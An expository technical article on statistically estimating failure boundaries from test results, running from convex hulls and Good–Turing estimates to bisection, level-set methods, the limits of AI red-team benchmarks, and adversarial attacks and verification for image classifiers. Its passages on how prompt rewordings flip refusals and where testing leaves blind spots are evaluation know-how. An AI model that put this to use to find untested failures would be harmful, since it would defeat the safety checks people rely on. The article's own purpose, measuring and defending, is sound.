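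$$2\delta' + \frac{4(n-1)}{n}\,\delta'' + \frac{2\theta}{n}$$

Here $\delta'$ is the average probability of the part of the region that changes when the tester removes one of $n$ points, and $\delta''$ is the same quantity when the tester starts with $n-1$ points. The last term is small because $\theta$ is at most 1/4. The estimate is therefore reliable if no single point changes the region much.

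Each failure has limited influence on the hull because any point inside the hull lies in a triangle formed by three of its vertices in two dimensions, or a simplex formed by at most $d+1$ of them in $d$ dimensions. Removing a failure can leave the point outside the hull only if that failure is one of those vertices. By symmetry, $\delta'$ is at most $(d+1)/n$ and $\delta''$ is at most $(d+1)/(n-1)$. Substituting these into the general bound gives the $(6d+7)/n$ above.

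The theorem also covers monotone regions. If a monotone region contains a point, it also contains every point that is higher on all coordinates (or, for some regions, every point that is lower on all of them). The gripper's failures form such a region when the coordinates are the object's mass and slipperiness. The natural estimate of the region is the free disposal hull, or staircase. A failure is one of its corners if no other failure involved an object that was at least as light and no more slippery. The number of corners divided by $n$ estimates the missing mass.

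For the gripper's 400 failures, the staircase has about 25 corners on average and misses about 6% of future failures, compared with 4% for the convex hull. The staircase misses more because it relies on weaker assumptions about the edge. Chatterjee and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the corner-count estimate by $3/n$ for any number of coordinates, so with 400 failures the typical error is below 9 percentage points.

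### Counting types of failure

Some failures have no useful coordinates, but testers can still sort them into types, such as the technique that an attack used. What the sample covers is then the set of types already seen. If a tester removes one failure, its type disappears from the sample only if it occurred exactly once. The leave-one-out estimate of the missing mass is therefore

$$\hat D = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

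where $n_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. If 100 failing prompts include 12 techniques that occur only once, about 12% of future failures should use a technique that the testers have not seen. The estimate requires independent draws, which adaptive search does not provide.

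Chatterjee and colleagues cite a bound by Robbins that puts the mean squared error at no more than $1/n$, so the typical error with 100 failures is at most 10 percentage points. A guarantee for a single sample is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a result by McAllester and Ortiz, under which the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true missing mass with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For 95% confidence, this is 52 percentage points with 100 failures and 5 points with 10,000.

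Types seen only two or three times may also be poorly tested. The same argument gives an estimate of the share of future failures whose type has occurred exactly $r$ times, which is $(r+1)N_{r+1}/n$, where $N_{r+1}$ is the number of types seen exactly $r+1$ times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to deployed machine learning systems, estimating how often they will encounter conditions that have fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data.

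Good–Turing concerns only the next failure. The related Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new types will appear in another $m$ failures after the first $n$. It multiplies the number of types seen exactly $r$ times by $(m/n)^r$, then alternately adds and subtracts these terms, starting with addition at $r = 1$. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that when $m$ is at least $n$, small changes in the counts can change the result greatly.

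The missing-mass estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide the types. If they treat "role-play" as one technique, the estimate may be low after a hundred role-play prompts. It may approach 100% if they count every persona as a separate technique, because most types may then occur only once, but an estimate that high shows only that the sample is too small for that level of detail.

### Too many coordinates

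The convex hull has the same problem when a tester uses many coordinates. According to Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, the hull of $k$ points in a $d$-dimensional ball fills at most $k/2^d$ of the ball's volume. A short proof uses a smaller ball for each of the $k$ points, with a diameter that runs from the centre of the large ball to that point. Together, these smaller balls cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most $1/2^d$ of its volume.

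With 1,000 failures and 20 coordinates, the hull fills less than 0.1% of such a region. Filling half of a 30-dimensional ball would take at least 537 million failures. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that the required number of points also grows at least exponentially with the dimension for a broad family of distributions on convex regions. To capture nearly all of a ball's volume, the number has to grow even faster, according to *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018).

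If the hull is almost empty, nearly every failure is a vertex. Sidorov shows that all $n$ points are vertices with probability above $1-\alpha$ if $n < \sqrt{\alpha\,2^d}$. For 30 coordinates and $\alpha = 0.05$, this covers samples of up to 7,327 failures. When every failure is a vertex, $V_n/n = 1$, which is an accurate estimate of the missing mass, but the area correction divides by zero.

The version by Baldin and Reiß still gives an estimate in this situation, but it depends largely on chance. Of 1,000 failures in a 20-dimensional ball, on average fewer than one lies inside the hull of the others. The correction multiplies the hull's volume by 1,001 if none does, by 500.5 if one does, and by 334 if two do, so a single failure can halve the estimate.

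Real data behave much the same way. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) took 512-dimensional image embeddings from a trained network, kept 10, 20 or 30 dimensions at random, and measured how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Image collection | Training images | Inside with 10 coordinates | Inside with 20 | Inside with 30 |
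|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A prompt embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so a hull around a few thousand failing prompts would contain almost none of the future failures. This is true even if the prompts vary in only a few ways, because the number of prompts needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Balestriero and colleagues placed points along a single winding curve and found that the hull still needed exponentially more points as the curve bent through more dimensions.

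A tester who counted hull vertices on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings would badly underestimate the missing mass, because flattening the data can move hull vertices into the interior. In another experiment, the data were the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others. Eight common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions all placed some corners inside the hull of the rest.

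The staircase also becomes less useful in high dimensions, although its error bound does not depend on the dimension. Suppose 400 failures are evenly spread over a ten-dimensional cube. The probability that one given failure is higher than another on all ten coordinates is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least 61% of the failures are corners. The estimated missing mass is then above 60% and probably accurate, but the staircase covers less than half of the failure region.

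### Regions with dents and holes

If the failure region is not convex, the hull also makes outward errors, meaning that it includes harmless inputs. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, prove that as samples are added, the hull converges to the convex hull of the true region, which fills in any dents and holes. Sampling more failures therefore increases the outward error. The vertex count does not measure this error because it estimates only how many failures lie outside the hull, and there may be none even when the hull contains many harmless inputs.

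The wrapping hull, which can have dents, is the smallest region of a chosen kind that contains all the points. The convex hull is the special case in which the chosen kind is convex regions. Another choice is $r$-convex regions, whose dents and holes are wide enough for a ball of radius $r$ to reach every point in them. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* tests the $r$-convex version on a ring with a small disc in its middle, with a total area of 0.620. The wrapping hull covers only 0.307, but multiplying by the same factor as for a convex hull, $(N+1)/(N_\circ+1)$, gives 0.578. With more points, a convex hull would approach 0.785, the area of the whole disc inside the ring's outer edge. The tester has to choose $r$, however, and the simulations show that too large a value can make the estimate much less accurate.

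*Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (Devroye and Wise, 1980) introduced an estimate that needs no assumption about dents in the failure region. The estimate is the union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on the failures. A small radius leaves gaps between the failures, while a large one extends the estimate beyond the region's edge by up to $\varepsilon$. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) explains that the typical distance between neighbouring failures shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so the radius has to shrink more slowly than that for the gaps to close.

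Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, give a more specific rule. The radius should be larger than

$$\left(\frac{2\ln n}{n\,\delta\,\omega_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The constant $\delta$ is a lower limit on the density of failures in small balls centred anywhere in the region, including balls that lie partly outside it. Sharp corners and thinning failures both make $\delta$ small. For the gripper's 400 failures, the sharpest corner is at a mass of 1 kg and a friction of 0.70, where $\delta$ is 0.38. The rule then requires a radius of 0.16, which pushes the estimated threshold up by about as much. The convex hull, by comparison, lies less than 0.01 inside the true edge on average. For 400 failures spread over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the required radius is 1.28, so each ball is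 wider than the cube.

The tester also cannot check whether the rule applies. Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample can show whether a positive $\delta$ exists, because a region can always have spikes too thin for any test to have hit. The tester can check the chosen radius $\varepsilon$ with a leave-one-out count. The share of observed failures with no other observed failure within $\varepsilon$ estimates the share of future failures that will fall outside the balls.

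### Padding the hull

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* keeps the convex hull and adds a margin of width $\varepsilon$ all the way round. Applied directly to a failure region, its guarantee works as follows. Cover the true boundary with $D$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$. If at least one failure lands in each ball, every point of the boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of a failure, and the padded hull contains the whole region. If each ball catches any one failure with probability at least $\Lambda$, the probability that $n$ failures leave some ball empty is at most

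$$D\,(1-\Lambda)^n$$

For the gripper's 400 failures and a margin of 0.22, about 14 balls cover the boundary, and the one at the sharpest corner contains 1.4% of the failures. The bound is 14 × 0.986⁴⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the padded hull contains the whole failure region with at least 95% confidence. The padding also makes the estimated threshold about 0.2 too high along most of the edge, so an operator who relies on it rejects many objects that the gripper could have held.

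When engineers use the method to find which states a system can reach, they choose how to sample the inputs, so they can calculate $\Lambda$. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output changes with the input, and it assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set. Someone mapping an unknown failure region has to guess $\Lambda$. If failures thin out towards the region's edge, $\Lambda$ can be far smaller than the guess, which makes the stated confidence too high.

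Padding needs fewer samples than a union of balls for the same guarantee, because the failures have to be close to every part of the boundary but not to every part of the interior. It still fills in dents and holes, so when the guarantee holds, both of its errors make the estimated region too large. This makes it more useful to an operator who needs to avoid failures than to a researcher who wants to know the region's true size.

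### When no test fails

All these methods need at least a few failures. If every test passes, there is nothing to draw a hull around, and without further assumptions the results say nothing about where a failure region might be. They do limit its probability. If the model fails with probability $p$ on each test, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit on $p$:

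$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. If the gripper held every object in ten tests, the limit would be 26%, or 30% by the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, its harm rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. If a developer passes only models that give no harmful responses, the test needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

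A developer who claims to have halved the harm rate needs more evidence, because a clean run is likely under both the old rate and the new one. Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

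A ratio of 1 would provide no evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after the clean run. Kaur defines a testing budget's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds.

| Higher harm rate | Clean prompts for under 5% chance of wrongly passing the model | Clean prompts to halve the odds against half that rate | Clean prompts to cut those odds tenfold |
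|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |

The largest benchmark that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so existing benchmarks can rule out common harms but not rare ones. For a harm rate below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output cannot halve the odds that the model has that rate.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a single observed harm. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harm in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate, which is stronger evidence than a clean run provides. At 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds the clean run 1.4 times as informative as the single harm. Both results then favour the lower rate, even the single harm, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harms in 520 prompts.

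The calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar ones. If each group has 25 prompts and the correlation within a group is 0.1, Kaur's approximation divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%. The limit applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from.

Skilled testing can provide much more evidence per trial. In an example by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign would find a harm 90% of the time if the model were unsafe and 10% of the time if its risk were acceptable. One such campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against either kind of model, finding nothing provides no evidence about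 which kind it is. The campaign counts as a single trial however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the earlier responses. To measure how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, a developer has to run it on a model already known to have the harmful capability. Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports that rate.

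## Combining failed and passed tests

The inward bias comes from using only one side of the boundary. In the first ten tests, the gripper's threshold had to lie between 0.33, the highest friction at which it dropped an object, and 0.47, the lowest at which it held one. As estimates of the threshold, these two values err in opposite directions, so their errors tend to cancel at the midpoint, which here happens to be exactly 0.40.

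Suppose the testers draw $n$ friction values uniformly between 0 and 1. The nearest test on each side of the edge is almost exactly $1/(n+1)$ away on average, so the expected gap between the highest drop and the lowest hold is about $2/(n+1)$. With 24 tests, the expected gap is 2/25 = 0.08, from 0.36 to 0.44 on average. The midpoint of the gap has a bias below one millionth and a typical error of 0.028, half that of the highest drop alone. Scaling up the highest of nine failures, roughly the number that 24 tests produce, left a typical error of 0.040.

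The midpoint is unbiased only if the tests are about equally dense on both sides of the edge. If the testers ran most of their tests at low friction, the lowest hold would usually be further from the edge than the highest drop, and the midpoint would be too high. The gap contains the edge however the tests are spread. The four drops alone gave a 95% upper limit of 0.70, assuming evenly spread failures. With the hold at 0.47, the edge is certainly no higher than 0.47, without that assumption.

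### Bisection

The testers can narrow the gap much faster by using the results so far to choose each friction value. They start from a drop at 0 and a hold at 1, and test the midpoint, 0.5. The gripper holds, so the edge is below 0.5. It then drops at 0.25 and 0.375 and holds at 0.4375, which leaves a gap of 0.0625. Every test halves the gap, so ten tests shrink it to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. Random testing would take about 2,000 tests to reach an average gap that small.

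This speed depends on three conditions. First, the outcome must switch between failing and passing only once. Suppose the gripper also fails between 0.70 and 0.80, where objects stick to its fingers. Bisection would find the edge at 0.40 and never test anything between 0.50 and 1, whereas 24 random tests would have a 92% chance of including at least one in the second failure region.

The outcomes must also be repeatable. If the chance of a drop falls in a straight line from 1 at zero friction to 0 at 0.40, it crosses 50% at 0.20. The second test, at 0.25, then has a 37.5% chance of producing a drop. If it does, bisection discards everything below 0.25, including the 50% point. The testers could repeat each test and use the majority outcome, but this takes many repetitions close to the boundary. At 0.21, where the chance of a drop is 47.5%, it takes about 1,100 repetitions for the majority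 to be right 95% of the time.

The third condition is that the labels are correct, since a single wrong label has the same effect as an unlucky outcome. The error can be detected because all later tests give the same result and the gap narrows toward the mislabelled value. Retesting both ends of the final gap takes little effort and can reveal the mistake.

### Certain bounds with several inputs

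With two or more inputs, a single pair of tests no longer encloses the whole boundary, but each test can still settle the outcome for many others if the failure region is monotone, as the gripper's is. A drop settles every object that is at least as heavy and has no more friction, and a hold settles every object that is no heavier and has at least as much. Bousquet (2010), in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities Under Monotonicity Constraints*, calls the inputs settled in these two ways failure-dominated and safety-dominated. The failure probability $p$ then lies between two bounds:

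$$P(\text{failure-dominated}) \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - P(\text{safety-dominated})$$

These bounds are certain rather than statistical, as long as the region is monotone and every outcome is repeatable and correctly labelled. The inputs that neither set covers form the undecided region, which contains the boundary.

Suppose the testers have run four tests on the gripper whose threshold rises from 0.30 for the lightest objects to 0.70 at 1 kg.

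| Mass (kg) | Friction | Outcome | Inputs settled | Area settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | drop | mass of 0.2 or more, friction up to 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | drop | mass of 0.7 or more, friction up to 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | hold | mass up to 0.4, friction of 0.60 or more | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | hold | mass up to 0.9, friction of 0.80 or more | 0.18 |

The two drop rectangles overlap by 0.09 and together cover 0.30. The two hold rectangles overlap by 0.08 and together cover 0.26. If mass and friction are uniform between 0 and 1, the failure probability is therefore between 0.30 and 0.74. The true probability is 0.50. A fifth test at a mass of 0.8 and a friction of 0.20 would not narrow this range, because the gripper is certain to drop that object. A test at a mass of 0.3 and a friction of 0.40 lies in the undecided region, and the gripper drops the object there, which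 raises the lower bound to 0.34.

The edge of the failure-dominated set is the same staircase that served as a one-sided estimate of a rising edge. The passed tests add a second staircase on the other side. With 800 random tests, each staircase misses about 0.03 of the input space on average, so the bounds on the share of inputs that fail are roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The usual 95% interval from the share of failed tests is slightly wider, at plus or minus 0.035, and is not guaranteed to contain the true share.

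Bousquet's method draws each new test at random from the undecided region. It also estimates $p$ as the value between the bounds that makes the observed sequence of passes and failures most probable. Bousquet tried it on a model of river floods with two uncertain inputs, the flow and the roughness of the river bed, and then added two more, the altitudes of the river bed at both ends. In the results below, the width of the bounds is a percentage of the true flood probability, and the spreads are standard deviations as percentages of the average estimate.

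| Inputs | Simulations | Width of the bounds | Spread of Bousquet's estimate | Spread with random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 48% | 14% | 190% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.12% | 60% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,400% | 82% | 99% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 300% | 20% | 31% |

Going from two inputs to four removed most of the advantage. A test at the centre of the input space determines the outcome for a quarter of the space when there are two inputs, but only a sixteenth when there are four. A later review, *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024), reports the same pattern for another function. After 200 tests, the gap between the bounds was at most 0.3 times the true probability with two inputs, and between 2.4 and 9 times with four.

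The review also describes bounds that do not require monotonicity but do require each test to return a numerical score that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The tester divides the input space into cubes and tests the centre of each. If the score at the centre differs from the failure threshold by more than $L$ times half the cube's side, the whole cube is on one side of the boundary. The tester splits the remaining cubes and repeats the process. With $d$ inputs and $n$ tests, the width of the bounds shrinks as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, and no method can do better under the same assumptions. Halving the width takes twice as many tests with two inputs and eight times as many with four. The main difficulty in practice is finding a value for $L$.

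### Walking along the boundary

A straight line from a failed test to a passed one crosses the boundary, so bisection along the line finds a boundary point whether or not the region is monotone. In *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025) use this bisection to start a walk along the boundary. Once the failed and passed tests are less than a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ apart, the algorithm draws a circle of radius $\varepsilon$ around each. The circles intersect at two points, and the algorithm next tests the one that lies ahead. The new test replaces the member of the pair that had the same result, so the pair stays on opposite sides of the boundary. The walk continues until it returns to its start.

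Almost every test therefore lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. On a standard test function with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, EDGE needed 973 tests, while a grid with the same spacing needed 14,641. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubled the number of tests for EDGE and quadrupled it for the grid. Goutham and colleagues also compared EDGE with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The classifier selected its own tests near its current boundary. With 973 tests, the average distance from the true boundary on their measure was 0.845 for the classifier and 0.103 for EDGE.

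EDGE works only in two input dimensions, because in three the spheres around the two tests meet in a circle of possible next steps. It also follows only the stretch of boundary where it starts. If the gripper had a separate patch of failures, the walk would never reach it.

### Choosing tests when outcomes are noisy or costly

Bisection and EDGE use only whether each test failed. If the failure criterion is a threshold on a numerical score, the tester also knows by how much each test passed or failed. A surrogate model uses this information to predict the scores of untested inputs, and running it takes almost no time compared with a real test. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score $\hat g(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with the distance from tested inputs.

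Finding where a score crosses a threshold $\theta$ is known as level-set estimation. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe several rules for choosing the next test. One of them, the straddle rule, picks the input with the highest value of

$$a(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\hat g(x) - \theta|$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.50. An input with a predicted score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.03 gets a value of 0.04. A second input, with a predicted score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, gets 0.09, so the tester runs the second input first, although its prediction is further from the threshold. An input with a predicted score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets −0.16, so its 95% interval lies entirely above the threshold. After each test or batch of tests, the tester refits the surrogate and applies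 the rule again.

Gaussian processes usually assume that scores change smoothly. Betti and colleagues tested the straddle rule on a four-input model of a genetic switch, whose output jumps from one state to another. After 250 simulations, the rule had not reached 0.95 from any starting set on the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that equals 1 for a perfect boundary. Support vector machines, which predict only which side of the boundary an input is on, did much better. In a 2024 review, Bousquet objects more broadly that most surrogate methods lack the guarantees that a certification authority is likely to require.

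When an input fails on some runs and passes on others, the tester also has to decide how often to repeat each test. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell, 2025) describes an algorithm that does this on a grid. The algorithm starts with large cells, estimates the score at a few points in each and interpolates between them. It then splits only the cells where the interpolated score comes close to the threshold at any point, relative to its expected error, so the small cells end up along the boundary.

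Smaller cells also need more samples at each point. In the experiments, halving a cell's width cuts the interpolation error to a quarter, and cutting the random error by the same factor takes 16 times as many samples at each point. With two inputs, halving the misclassified area takes 5.7 times as much work with the adaptive grid and 8 times with a uniform one. Experiments on two functions with known level sets matched the predicted rates.

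Croci and colleagues also mapped the shapes and loads for which a beam of randomly varying stiffness has a 5% chance of bending too far. This is the same kind of boundary as one where the elicitation probability is 5%. Their schedule starts with 16 simulations per point and multiplies that number by 16 at each halving, so it reaches about a million per point after four halvings. For a language model, this would require about a million responses to a single prompt. A tester who can collect only a few hundred has to accept a less precise boundary.

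### The 30–70% band in ROBOGATE

Kim used a simpler approach for the robot arm, which can also give different outcomes under identical settings. Kim first ran 20,000 simulations spread evenly over the test conditions, half with the two-fingered arm and half with a suction gripper. The two-fingered arm succeeded in 33.3% of its runs. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition, such as friction or mass, into ten bins and calculated the success rate in each. Bins with a success rate between 30% and 70% marked the boundary zone for that condition. Finally, Kim ran 10,000 more simulations of the two-fingered arm with every condition inside its boundary zone, with extra runs for heavy objects at low friction.

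In the second stage, the arm succeeded in 63.9% of runs. Kim expected about 40% of these runs to fall in the 30–70% band if the narrowed ranges were sampled evenly, but 31.1% did. One likely reason is that each bin averages over all the other conditions, so a bin with a 50% success rate can combine light objects that the arm held with heavy ones that it dropped, and include few runs near the boundary.

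Kim judged the gain by fitting a model that predicts failure from the test conditions and measuring its AUC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both. But the second model also had twice as much data, so part of the gain may come from the number of extra runs rather than their location. AUC also measures how well the model ranks runs everywhere, which makes it a poor measure of how accurately the model places the boundary.

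Averaged over the other conditions, the success rate crossed 50% at a friction of 0.49 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.55). For mass, it crossed 50% at 0.42 kg, but the 95% interval was wide (0.10 to 0.75 kg) because the effect of mass depends on other conditions such as friction. Kim suggests 0.49 as a lower limit on friction for real use. At that limit the arm would fail about half the time, but Kim's deployment standard requires a success rate of at least 92%. The tests did not target the 92% boundary, which an operator would need.

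The map also applies only to the scripted controller that moved the arm. Kim ran seven learned control models on a separate set of 68 scenarios. All seven failed every scenario, while the scripted controller passed them all. These results can't bracket the learned models' failure boundaries, because that takes both passed and failed tests.

### Missing a stretch of boundary

Testing near the estimated boundary works badly if the estimate is wrong. Betti and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests for a support vector machine on three wavy boundaries in a square. Margin sampling tests the inputs nearest to the classifier's current boundary. Cluster sampling groups the inputs near that boundary and tests one from the centre of each group. On the second boundary, each method began with 10 tests and added 10 at a time up to 150, and the results are averages over 200 starting sets.

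Margin and cluster sampling both tended to miss whole stretches of this boundary. They did worse than random sampling on Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other. Both methods choose new tests near the classifier's current boundary. If the first few tests miss a bend, that boundary is too straight, and most later tests refine it where it already is.

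The F1 score can hide such a miss. It combines precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the classifier predicts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the gripper's threshold is 0.50 for every mass, and one tester estimates it at 0.494 throughout. Now suppose the threshold is still 0.50 except in a band of masses 0.02 kg wide, where an awkward shape raises it to 0.80, and a second tester misses the band.

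| Measure of error | Edge 0.006 too low everywhere | Narrow band missed |
|---|---|---|
| Area on the wrong side | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| F1 score | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Average distance between the boundaries | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.006 | 0.30 |

The F1 score and the misclassified area are the same for both testers because the missed band is narrow. If objects arrive evenly spread over all masses and frictions, both errors cause the same number of unexpected drops. But an operator who relies on the second estimate will be wrong by 0.30 about some objects, and an attacker looking for failures would concentrate on those. Calculating the Hausdorff distance requires the true boundary, so testers can use it to compare methods on artificial problems but not to check their map of a real model.

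Betti and colleagues' own method sends simulated particles along the classifier's current boundary and picks new tests that are far apart. It gave the smallest Hausdorff distances on the more strongly curved boundaries. On the third and most complicated boundary, random sampling did best in the early stages, so they suggest starting with a larger set of spread-out tests when a tester expects a complicated boundary. They warn that their method refines a stretch of boundary that the initial tests have found, and has no obvious way to discover a separate one. Tests chosen in any of these ways are not a random sample, so the share that fail does not estimate the failure probability.

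### Why a pass says less about a prompt

If the gripper holds an object when friction is 0.47, it will also hold similar objects at 0.60 or 0.90. But when a model refuses a prompt, testers can't conclude that it will refuse similar prompts, because prompts that fail can be very similar to prompts that pass, as Heverin's rewordings showed. Prompts have no known property that, like friction for the gripper, always makes the result safer as it increases.

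A limit on how fast behaviour changes doesn't help much either. Suppose a judge gives a refusal a harm score of 0.1, the failure threshold is 0.5, and changing one word can move a prompt by 0.05 in an embedding while raising its score from 0 to 1. The limit must then allow the score to change by at least 20 per unit of distance. The refusal therefore rules out failure within a distance of at most 0.4/20 = 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 that changing one word can move a prompt.

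Somebody could use a failing prompt to make the model fail, even though that prompt doesn't show that nearby prompts fail too. Passing prompts are mainly useful for estimating how often the model fails, where each one counts as much as a failing prompt.

Bisection still works between two particular prompts. Suppose 16 single-word changes, made one after another, turn a prompt that the model refuses into one that it answers. At least one of these changes must flip the outcome, and if the outcomes are repeatable, bisection finds such a change in four tests. The tester then has two prompts that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the same 16 changes were made in a different order, the outcome might flip at a different word.

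## Estimating the distance from one input to the nearest failure

A limit on how fast a score can change rules out failures near a passing test, but for prompts the limit has to be so large that it rules out very little. The idea works better for image classifiers, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and a tester who has the network's weights can calculate how steeply its outputs change at any image. Researchers have used this approach to estimate the distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest misclassified one.

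The smallest adversarial change is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier err. If the classifier correctly assigns the image $x_0$ to class $c$, it is

$$\Delta = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{the classifier assigns } x_0+\delta \text{ to a class other than } c\}$$

The distance from a passing input to the nearest failure is its distance to the failure boundary. An object with a friction of 0.47 is 0.07 from the gripper's boundary at 0.40. For images, researchers usually measure the size of the change $\delta$ as a Euclidean distance or as the largest change to any single pixel.

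### Attacks and proofs

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to the input that makes the classifier err. If it finds one of size 0.5, then 0.5 is an upper bound on the size of the smallest such change, but a better search might find a much closer failure. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. This is another case of the inward bias, because every failure an attack finds lies inside the failure region or on its edge.

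Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran two attacks on a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. To cause a misclassification, the iterative fast gradient sign method needed an average Euclidean change of 0.721, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 0.195. A tester who used only the first attack would have overestimated the distance almost fourfold. When they measured the largest change to any pixel instead, the first attack needed a slightly smaller change than the second, 0.018 against 0.023.

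The estimated distance also depends on how well the attack is implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks against the smallest change that any of the attacks had found for each image, which is itself an upper bound on the true distance. Only a few implementations consistently came close to it. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different distances, and several contained programming errors.

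Formal verification gives a lower bound on the distance by proving that no change up to a certain size makes the classifier err. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compares these bounds with the distances found by attacks and, for very small networks, with the exact distance. The figures below measure the largest change to a pixel, averaged over 100 images. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

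| Network | Proven lower bound | Exact distance | Smallest change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0082 | not feasible | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.0009 | not feasible | 0.0187 |

The attack's distance is 2.6 times the proven bound for the smallest network and about 20 times the bound for the largest. The true distance for the largest network could therefore be anywhere from the bound to about 20 times the bound. Verifiers have improved since 2018, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

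### How CLEVER works

In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a statistical estimate that does not depend on any attack and works on networks too large to verify.

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. For the chosen class $c$ and another class $j$, the margin is the difference between their scores:

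$$g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$$

The margin is positive at the original image and has to fall to zero before class $j$ can win. The length of the gradient of $g$ is the steepest rate at which the margin changes at a given image. If $L$ is the largest such rate anywhere within a distance $R$ of $x_0$, class $j$ cannot win within a distance of

$$\min\!\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right)$$

This is the same division that gave a safe distance of 0.02 around a refused prompt. The formula caps the distance at $R$ because $L$ applies only within that range.

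Calculating the margin takes one run of the network, but finding $L$ would require checking every image in the ball of radius $R$. CLEVER estimates $L$ from random images by treating it as the endpoint of a distribution.

1. Draw 1,024 random images from the ball, calculate the gradient's length at each, and keep the largest value.
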